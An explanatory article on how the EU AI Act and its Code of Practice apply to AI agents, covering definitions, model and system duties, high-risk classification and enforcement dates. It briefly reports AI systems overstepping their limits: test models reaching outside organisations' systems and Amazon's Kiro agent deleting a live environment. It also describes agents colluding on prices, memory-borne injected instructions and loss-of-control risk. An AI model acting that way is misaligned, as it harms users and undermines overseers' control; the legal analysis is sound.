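# The claim that the EU AI Act does not cover AI agents

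## The claim and the Act's definitions

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. A document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists the Act's four levels of risk: a few banned practices, high-risk uses subject to strict requirements, uses that require transparency towards the people who encounter them, and everything else, which the Act leaves mostly unregulated.

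The EU AI Act never mentions AI agents, but its definitions cover them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, with limited human oversight. For example, an agent asked about flights to Lisbon searches the fares, chooses one and pays for it, while a chatbot only writes a reply. Agents came into wide use only after lawmakers had finished their work, and some people have concluded that the Act does not cover them. They are wrong about the definitions, but some of what they mean is harder to dismiss.

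### Models, systems and who answers for them

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. Under recital 97 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), a model is an essential part of an AI system but becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the components that turn a model into an agent. In a typical design, these components work in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model returns a request, such as a search for flights on a certain day. The scaffolding, not the model, runs the search on the airline's website, then sends the model the results and prompts it for the next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the job is done or a person steps in.

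According to a white paper from the appliedAI Institute, the 2021 proposal did not mention generative AI. The think tank CERRE (2025) says models such as ChatGPT then led lawmakers to add a parallel set of rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. Those rules are in Chapter V of the Act, with extra duties for the most capable models. The requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III.

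A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a start-up builds a travel-booking agent on an OpenAI model and sells it to a law firm, OpenAI is the model provider, the start-up is the system provider and the law firm is the deployer. A lab that sells an agent built on its own model is both the model provider and the system provider.

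The Act's rules take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the GPAI duties since August 2025. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency rules, and 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for the rules on high-risk systems, depending on the type. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk dates. The heaviest duties that could apply to an agent as a system have therefore not started yet, which probably contributes to the belief that agents are unregulated.

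### Three claims that go by one name

The unqualified claim that agents fall outside the Act appears mainly in headlines and trade writing. WatersTechnology's *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo* is a fair example. It opens by stating that "AI agents do not formally exist" in the Act, but its next sentence largely retracts this by explaining that the omission is by design, because the law regulates AI systems and not specific types of models. The gap it then describes is much narrower than the headline suggests, because it concerns high-risk agentic systems.

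Werner (2025) wrote in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, an article on the website of the auditing firm BABL AI, that a new report had found a risk that agents "may escape regulation altogether". Werner credited the report to CEPS, a Brussels think tank, but it came from The Future Society, and one of the report's two authors has summarised it in nearly the opposite way.

In *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, the law firm Steptoe tells clients that agents are "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law". Other EU laws would regulate agents even if the AI Act did not cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive among the rules that bind agent providers alongside the Act.

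A different claim is that the Act covers agents but its rules fit them badly. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) says the Act "applies to agents in principle, but falls short in practice". *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues at length that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear limits when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that one can tell which company is responsible for what. An agent that plans its own steps and picks its own tools strains all of these assumptions.

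Other sources are harsher. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a "foundational flaw" in the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for the system. A University of Pavia policy brief, CERNAI (2026), argues that the categories of product-based risk assessment "do not have the resources to describe what agentic systems do". The ACM Europe TPC (2025), a policy committee of computer scientists, says more mildly that the Act "only partially addresses" the systemic risks of agents. All three criticize the Act as a law that applies to agents.

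The last claim is that the Act covers agents, but not while their makers are still testing them. It became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports. The Commission disagrees, at least where an escaped model affects the EU market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says there is no clear consensus. The dispute is over the Act's exemption for research and testing, so it does not support the idea that the Act excludes agents on sale.

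### An email-and-travel agent under Article 3(1)

Whether the Act covers agents depends first on Article 3(1), which defines an AI system. For example, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox, calendar and payment card might read an invitation to a meeting in Lisbon, find and book a flight and a hotel within a budget, and add them to the calendar.

The definition requires a "machine-based system", which plainly includes software on a server. The system must also be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The assistant has some autonomy, since it picks a flight without a person approving each search, and the text sets no upper limit. *Mind The Gap* objects that autonomy in an agent is not a level or a slider, and that the phrase shows a misunderstanding of the engineering. Perhaps it does, but the phrase still covers a system that has a great deal of autonomy.

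The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so an assistant qualifies whether or not it learns to prefer aisle seats. The objectives can be "explicit or implicit". In the example, the user states a budget but leaves unstated the wish to avoid landing at three in the morning.

The system must also infer, from the input it receives, how to generate its outputs. This requirement separates AI from ordinary software, and recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules that people wrote. A mail filter that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" does not meet it. The assistant does, because it reads "see you on the 12th, we start at nine" and works out that the user needs a flight on the 11th, although no programmer wrote a rule for that sentence.

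A flight booking by the assistant counts as an output under the Act's definition. Someone arguing that agents fall outside the definition would probably object that a booking is an action, while the Act lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". But the words "such as" before the list make it open, and choosing the 7:40 flight over the 9:15 is a decision in any case. The definition also doesn't require a person to stand between the output and its effect, only that outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". The booking changes an airline's database and a bank balance, and a few days later the passenger travels to Lisbon.

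The assistant therefore meets every element of the definition, whatever it is called. Article 3(1) describes what a system does, not how it is built, just as a speed limit for motor vehicles covers electric cars without an amendment. The Act's rules for models are less neutral about technology. A GPAI model counts as having high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and CERRE considers such thresholds a significant move away from technological neutrality. A number like that can become outdated in a way that Article 3(1) does not. The definition is broad, but meeting it brings few duties by itself, because most of the Act's system-level requirements apply only if the system is also found to be high-risk.

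### Where the edges are

Gardhouse and colleagues write that "most" agents are AI systems. The qualifier is sensible because vendors use the word "agent" loosely. A product that runs a fixed script is ordinary software even if its vendor calls it an agent, and it falls outside the Act for the same reason as the mail filter.

A company might train a narrow model only to trade electricity and let it place orders by itself. This agent is an AI system because it infers, makes decisions and affects a market. But Article 3(63) reserves the term GPAI model for models with "significant generality", and the Act has no general duties for models that lack it. Only the rules for AI systems therefore apply to the trading agent, and if its use is not high-risk, very little of the Act applies to it.

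The line between model and system can also be hard to draw in practice, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) is devoted to this problem. An agent that works in the background may have no user interface. That should not matter much, because recital 97 gives a user interface only as an example of a further component, and a connection to a mailbox or a payment service is surely another.

### Two layers of rules, three kinds of company

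The fullest early answer to the claim is *Ahead of the Curve*, which Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote for The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in June 2025. Its main argument, which Staes-Polet gave in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* shortly before publication, is that an agent is a GPAI model with scaffolding on top, so regulation can apply to the model and the agent at the same time. Chapter V binds the model's provider, who has to consider both its own agents and those that other companies build on the model. Chapter III applies to the agent as a system if its use is high-risk, but Staes-Polet said it was "an open question" whether a given agent qualifies.

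Oueslati and Staes-Polet then asked who should do what. From a literature review and expert interviews they drew up a set of measures under four heads: risk assessment, transparency, technical controls and human oversight. Gilmurray, in *Governing AI Agents*, a podcast episode about the report, goes through them in detail. The pattern is that the model provider builds the basic machinery, the system provider fits it to a particular agent, and the deployer operates it and reports back. Six of the measures divide up like this:

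| Measure | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Maps the broad ways the model could cause harm | Writes detailed scenarios for its own agent | Assesses effects on people's rights, possibly with AI Office templates |
| Live monitoring | Builds the tools, may suggest alert thresholds | Tunes the thresholds | Reports problems, suspends the agent if necessary |
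| Activity logs | Builds the logging infrastructure | Sets up detailed logging and retention rules | Keeps the logs |
| Emergency shutdown | Builds the basic mechanism | Decides when and how to use it | Tests it and trains staff |
| Approval checkpoints | Builds the checkpoint infrastructure | Chooses what triggers a pause | Provides staff who understand what they approve |
| Permissions | Builds the permission system | Sets what the agent may access | Checks the settings against actual use |

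For the travel assistant, a checkpoint might mean a pause before any payment above a set sum, and a permission might let it read the calendar but not the user's medical correspondence. The Act does not list these measures. The two authors tied them to its articles, and much of the scheme is advice on how to meet duties that the Act states in general terms. They acknowledged that the scheme has drawbacks. A full log of the travel assistant's work is close to a copy of the user's mailbox, and people who must approve dozens of steps a day start to approve them without reading.

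The work is spread across several companies because no single one knows enough. The lab understands the model, the start-up understands the product, and the law firm sees how the product is used day to day. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others, which *Ahead of the Curve* treats as a "many hands" problem. The paper still puts particular weight on model providers, who have the most expertise and money.

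Gilmurray lists four open questions: whether an agent is legally distinct from its model; when an agent keeps enough generality to count as a general-purpose AI system; whether a provider can avoid high-risk status simply by stating that high-risk uses are not allowed; and whether a company that builds an agent has thereby modified the model, and so takes on some of the model provider's duties. The answers could shift obligations from one company to another. They would also affect supervision, because on the report's reading the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, takes the lead when one company makes both the model and the agent, and national authorities do so otherwise. These questions arise only because the Act applies to agents, and they concern which of its rules apply and to whom.

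The European Commission reaches the same conclusion more briefly. Its published answer says that an agent will typically contain at least a GPAI model, and will be an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. Agents are not a separate category, but the definitions in Articles 3(1) and 3(63) are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for AI systems and GPAI models apply to them. The Commission says "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different kinds of things, which allows for exceptions such as the electricity trader.

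The answer ends by describing the Commission's regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage" and promising to keep watching the field and, if needed, develop strategies for the risks. This caveat more likely concerns what else agents may require than whether the definitions cover them. However, the help page does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on how to interpret Article 3(1).

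## Duties on the models behind agents

Chapter V of the Act covers agents indirectly, by regulating the general-purpose AI (GPAI) models inside them. A lab that supplies a GPAI model has the same duties whether its customers build chatbots or agents.

### When a model carries systemic risk

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model generally counts as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. "Language" includes code, so a model sold only for programming agents can qualify. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count, while one trained with less compute than the threshold may qualify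 if its abilities are broad. Almost any language model that can plan a trip will count as GPAI.

Under Article 51, a GPAI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be before training starts, since labs plan their computing power in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission advises providers making this argument to describe, among other things, the tools they expect the model to use. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs safeguards still carries the risk.

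The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools (point (e)). Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, but the Commission writes in its answer on agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. An agent needs both from its model, so point (e) is relevant to agents even though it doesn't mention them.

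### What the provider then owes

Article 53 requires every GPAI provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

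These duties continue after release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run, and treats any later work on it by the same provider as part of the same model. So a lab that further trains its model to operate a web browser can't treat the earlier risk assessment as finished.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice gives a method for testing a model that will run agents, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the chapter, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties. Recital (b) states that the chapter concerns models and not AI systems, but that risk assessment should include the software into which others may foreseeably build the model. Otherwise a provider could test the model by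 itself, find it harmless, and leave others to test the agent built on it.

Appendix 3.2 applies this to testing. Signatories must test the model under conditions that match how they expect people to use it, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. They must also consider products that already use similar models, if they know of them and cannot rule out that their own model will be used similarly. These conditions can make a large difference to the results. A model asked in a chat window how to break into a server may give an answer that a tester dismisses as vague, but with a command line the same model can attempt the break-in, read the error message and keep trying.

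Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1.4 require every signatory to always assess the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three risks it must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatory writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. But each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two labs could reach different conclusions about similar models. Gardhouse and Oueslati have asked the AI Office to explain what adequate mitigation of loss of control would look like for agents.

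To find other risks, signatories work through lists of possible sources. Appendix 1.3.1 includes the abilities to operate autonomously, plan far ahead and use tools (points 5, 7 and 13). Appendix 1.3.3 includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems (points 1, 4 and 12). Appendix 1.3.2 includes a model's tendencies to collude with other AI systems and to fail to coordinate with them (points 9 and 10). A signatory must consider collusion but, unlike with loss of control, may conclude that it creates no systemic risk in its case.

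The Code is less strict about safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations that are appropriate and withstand attack, and then gives examples. Point 7 in the list covers techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as identifiers for models and specialised communication protocols. Because these techniques are only examples, a signatory can choose other safeguards. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, nevertheless counts them among the Code's requirements.

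Signatories must also keep their assessment up to date. Measure 7.6 requires a new report to the AI Office when something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable. Its examples include access to additional tools and changes in how AI systems use the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

### Company A's model in company B's agent

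Suppose company A, an American lab, trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU. Company B, a start-up in Ghent, adds a planning loop, memory, a link to suppliers' catalogues and a payment account. Company B sells the result to small factories as a purchasing agent.

A is the provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk, wherever its offices are, and must appoint a representative in the EU. It must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. If A has signed the Code and plans for or knows of purchasing agents that use its model, it must test the model with the kinds of tools those agents use. Neither article requires A to inspect B's agent. B is responsible for the finished product under the rules for AI systems. If A sold its own purchasing agent, Measure 3.5 would also require it to monitor the model inside that agent.

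Providers like A must supply the information B needs without being asked, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the tasks A intends the model for, its acceptable use policy, how the model interacts with outside software, the tools and instructions needed to integrate it, the maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results are not on the list, but Article 53 also requires the information to give B a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. B could rely on that requirement to ask how often the model makes payments it shouldn't. A might reply that the figure is a trade secret, which the same article protects. B has no general right to A's full technical documentation or its report on systemic risks, which are for the authorities.

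One question on Gilmurray's list was whether building an agent counts as modifying the model. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after *Ahead of the Curve*, largely settle it. A company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For B, that would mean more than 10^25 operations of further training. Its planning loop and payment link require no training, because they leave the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Fine-tuning the model on a few thousand purchase orders would also be far below the limit. A company that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes.

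One exception does not depend on computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a lab supplies a model outside the EU and explicitly excludes its use in the EU, a company that then puts the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

### Smaller models and labs that did not sign

If B had chosen a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, Article 55 would normally not apply, and the model's provider would have no duty to assess loss of control. If the model were also free and open-source, with its weights and architecture public, its provider would not have to give B the information in Annex XII either.

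The 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. That helps with a small model that is unusually capable, but does little about a mediocre model with dangerous tools, because designation requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission acknowledges that this standard rises over time. A model that would have led the field in 2025 may be unremarkable in 2027 and still be able to run a purchasing agent or carry out a fraud.

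The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter worry that its duties will apply to too many models. They wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to limit the duties to frontier models, for instance by updating the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. Their case is strong for risks that only the best models create, but weaker for agents, since some of the harm an agent can do depends more on its permissions than on the quality of its model.

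The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still has the duties in Articles 53 and 55, where they apply to its models, and must show the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a lab that tested a tool-using model without tools would struggle to meet that standard. A company that doesn't sign could, however, argue for a different list of risks. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025 that Meta had refused to sign.

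A more practical gap is that providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with these duties, even though the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Until that deadline, an agent may be built on an older model that nobody has assessed under the Act.

### What a model provider can foresee

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools and surroundings. Company A can foresee that someone will connect its model to a payment account, but it can hardly foresee that B's memory component will store a supplier's message and later feed it back to the model as an instruction. The Code allows for this by limiting many of its requirements to what is reasonably foreseeable or known to the signatory. Gardhouse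 and Oueslati have asked the AI Office to explain what "foreseeable" covers when others build agents on a model.

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires monitoring after release, and Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for companies like B to report serious incidents. These measures reveal problems only after they occur, but no test before release could find them all. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that some risks are best handled in the model. For example, it is more reliable for A to stop its model from reproducing sensitive training data than for every agent builder to add a filter.

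They also cite the amended Article 25(2) as a partial remedy. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be adapted that way. This probably would not help B, because A supplied a model, not a system.

### Harm between agents of different companies

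Suppose B's purchasing agent negotiates with a sales agent that company C has built on another lab's model. Over several months, the two agents settle into a pattern that keeps prices high, though nobody told them to and no single message looks improper. A and the other lab have each assessed their own model, but neither has assessed how the two interact.

Nugteren gives two examples as evidence that such risks are real. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren concludes that the failure came solely from the interaction. But the paper's title suggests that a person combines the models on purpose, so the experiment is better evidence about misuse than about agents that interact by chance. The second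 example, the Flash Crash of 2010, is closer to chance interaction. Trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in market value, although no single program had malfunctioned.

The Code's entries on collusion and failed coordination address this only in part. As Nugteren argues, a test for such tendencies examines one model and cannot detect behaviour that exists only when several interact. Providers also cannot test a model against every possible partner. The brief proposes that providers test how their models behave under competitive pressure and conflicting instructions, take part in shared test environments, and disclose where they have done no multi-agent testing. All of this is feasible, and a lab could start by testing its model against its rivals' models.

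Finding the cause afterwards is harder. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI methods identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. The researchers had complete logs, whereas B and C would each have only their own. Nugteren therefore wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers and the AI Office to coordinate investigations across companies.

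A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. Two agents overcharging a few factories would fall far short of that, although competition law might apply. Even for larger harms, Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in the Code on how to mitigate risks that arise between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

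## When an agent is high-risk, and what applies when it is not

An agent provider's duties depend on what the agent is for, unlike a model provider's. Chapter III of the Act applies to an agent that ranks job applicants, because that use is high-risk, but not to an agent that sorts holiday photos with the same model and tools.

### The two routes in Article 6

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must check under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. An agent that adjusts the dose of an infusion pump would probably qualify. A system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III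 system that, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the product route to high-risk classification. A system used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

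The Omnibus also added agents by name to the Act, whose 2024 text never mentions them. The new Annex XIV lists the types of AI system that outside bodies can apply to assess, and one entry covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". These assessments exist only for high-risk systems, so lawmakers evidently expect some agents to be high-risk.

### The purpose of a general agent

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is hard to determine for an agent. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a spreadsheet can plan a conference or rank job applicants, and its design doesn't show which task the provider intended. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. One of Gilmurray's open questions was whether a provider could avoid high-risk status simply by stating that high-risk uses are not allowed.

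The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, require more than a bare statement that high-risk uses are excluded. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The system is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable given its capabilities. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. The limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all materials.

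Under the draft, vagueness about what an agent is for counts against its provider. Gardhouse and colleagues had described the opposite risk, that adaptable agents with a large real-world impact might escape the Act's core duties because nobody could say in advance what they were for. A provider can still stay outside Chapter III by excluding the Annex III uses everywhere it describes the agent, even if the agent is able to rank applicants. The draft's general principles concern how the provider describes the system, and do not expressly require the provider to block the excluded uses.

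Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents, so that one extracts qualifications from CVs, another scores them and a third writes the shortlist. In a passage that Enzai, a compliance company, quotes, the Commission treats the combination as a single AI system, and extends this to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, only genuinely separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work can stay outside the high-risk category. Human involvement doesn't change the classification either, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm, because it doesn't alter what the system is for.

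According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June 2026. It appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, and some cases will remain unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. That study predates the final Act, but the article also gives current examples of unclear cases, such as whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as part of a vocational training institution.

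### An agent sold to screen applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, arranges interviews and drafts rejections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes this agent as high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III and applies all of Chapter III to it. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because ranking people from their personal data is profiling. The company also cannot avoid the classification by leaving the final choice to the employer. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

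The company must manage risks throughout the agent's life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and build in logging. It must also design the agent for human oversight and for appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires no outside assessment for employment systems, so the company checks its own compliance and then registers the agent in an EU database. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and inform the applicants.

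These duties start on 2 December 2027. An agent on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to release early. A vendor that keeps rebuilding its agent around newer models may soon lose the exemption.

### A general assistant that an employer turns to screening

Suppose an employer subscribes to a general assistant for letters and meeting notes, and its HR department connects the assistant to the applications inbox to shortlist candidates. Responsibility for the screening depends on how the provider presented the assistant.

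On the Commission's reading, the assistant was high-risk from the start if the provider advertised it for any office task and excluded nothing. The provider then has the Chapter III duties, and the employer is only a deployer. If the provider consistently excluded recruitment, the assistant became high-risk only when the employer changed its purpose. Article 25(1) then makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as a company that sells a dedicated screening agent. Those duties include writing technical documentation, which few personnel departments could do for software they did not build.

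The original provider's duty to cooperate under the amended Article 25(2) is supposed to help with this, and the Omnibus added fines for breaching it. But because of the opt-out, the wording that keeps a general assistant out of the high-risk category will often also free its provider from this duty. The duty will therefore probably matter most for narrower products, such as a travel-booking agent whose provider never thought of recruitment and so never excluded it.

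Article 25(4) may help the employer more, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. It has no comparable opt-out, although it exempts most free and open-source suppliers.

It is also unclear how much use changes a system's purpose. A manager who pastes three CVs into the assistant once has arguably just misused it, but connecting it permanently to the applications inbox looks like giving it a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

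### A coding agent that deletes a live system

Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment (the system customers use) and caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, the company's cloud service.

Writing and deploying software is not an Annex III use. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, which arguably includes a cloud region that hospitals depend on. But an agent that its provider sells to speed up programming is hard to describe as a safety component, especially now that Article 6 excludes tools used solely for automation or efficiency. The exception for failures that endanger health and safety might apply to an agent that maintains a power grid's control software, but probably not to an ordinary coding agent.

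Chapter III therefore places no requirements on such an agent's provider, who does not have to set up a risk management system, provide for activity logs or include a means of stopping the agent. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, does not apply either. The Act also does not require the company using the agent to make it ask a person before deleting anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists two main sets of rules that coding agents can trigger: Article 50 of the Act, on transparency, and the Cyber Resilience Act, if the code goes into products with digital elements. Article 50 could only have ensured that Amazon's engineers knew they were working with an AI system, and they surely knew that already.

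The provider of the model inside the agent may still have duties under the Act, but those concern systemic risks, not one company's deleted servers. In a case like this, the claim that the Act does not cover agents is wrong because the agent meets the Act's definition, although the Act has almost no practical effect.

### What applies to every agent, and when

Article 5 bans certain practices whatever a system's risk level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An AI sales agent that keeps pressing a confused pensioner until he buys a second funeral plan could well break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

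The newest ban covers sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible. Lawmakers can evidently base a rule on what a system can do. A similar test in Article 6 would suit general agents better than one based on the provider's description, though it would make far more of them high-risk.

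Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If a travel assistant telephones a hotel in Lisbon, the receptionist must be told that the caller is software. Providers must also mark synthetic content, and deployers must tell people when a system recognises their emotions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that telling people is harder when emotion recognition is one of many functions of a tutoring agent, because the deployer may struggle to explain when it operates.

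Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff. It may be the system-level duty most relevant to the Kiro incident, since it concerns how well people understand the tools they use. The Omnibus removed the requirement that companies ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August. The full sequence of dates, as amended, is as follows:

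| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
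| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

### Accuracy and robustness

Even where the high-risk rules apply, they may not work well for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses its criticisms on the agents that the Act regulates most heavily, which are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues examine five challenges: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

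Article 15 is the main provision on performance. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistency in both. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. An image classifier has one because people can label the test pictures in advance. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. Measuring consistency doesn't solve this problem, because in practice it means measuring how much the accuracy or robustness scores vary over time.

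Anthropic's experiment with an office vending machine shows the difficulty. In 2025 the company had its model Claude stock the machine, set prices and try to make a profit. Claude found suppliers and identified what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a PlayStation. Newer models are more capable, but the measurement problem remains. Testing Claude's ability to find suppliers would have done little to predict how it handled customers who wanted free goods.

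This criticism is sound, but only partly specific to agents. There is also no undisputed right answer when a conventional program scores job applicants, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite legal commentators who make the same objection to Article 15 for AI systems in general.

They consider robustness a better fit because it concerns whether a system keeps working as conditions change. But they object that Article 15 treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, to be addressed with backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, the article focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. Backups don't help when an agent gradually starts to pursue its goal in an unwanted way.

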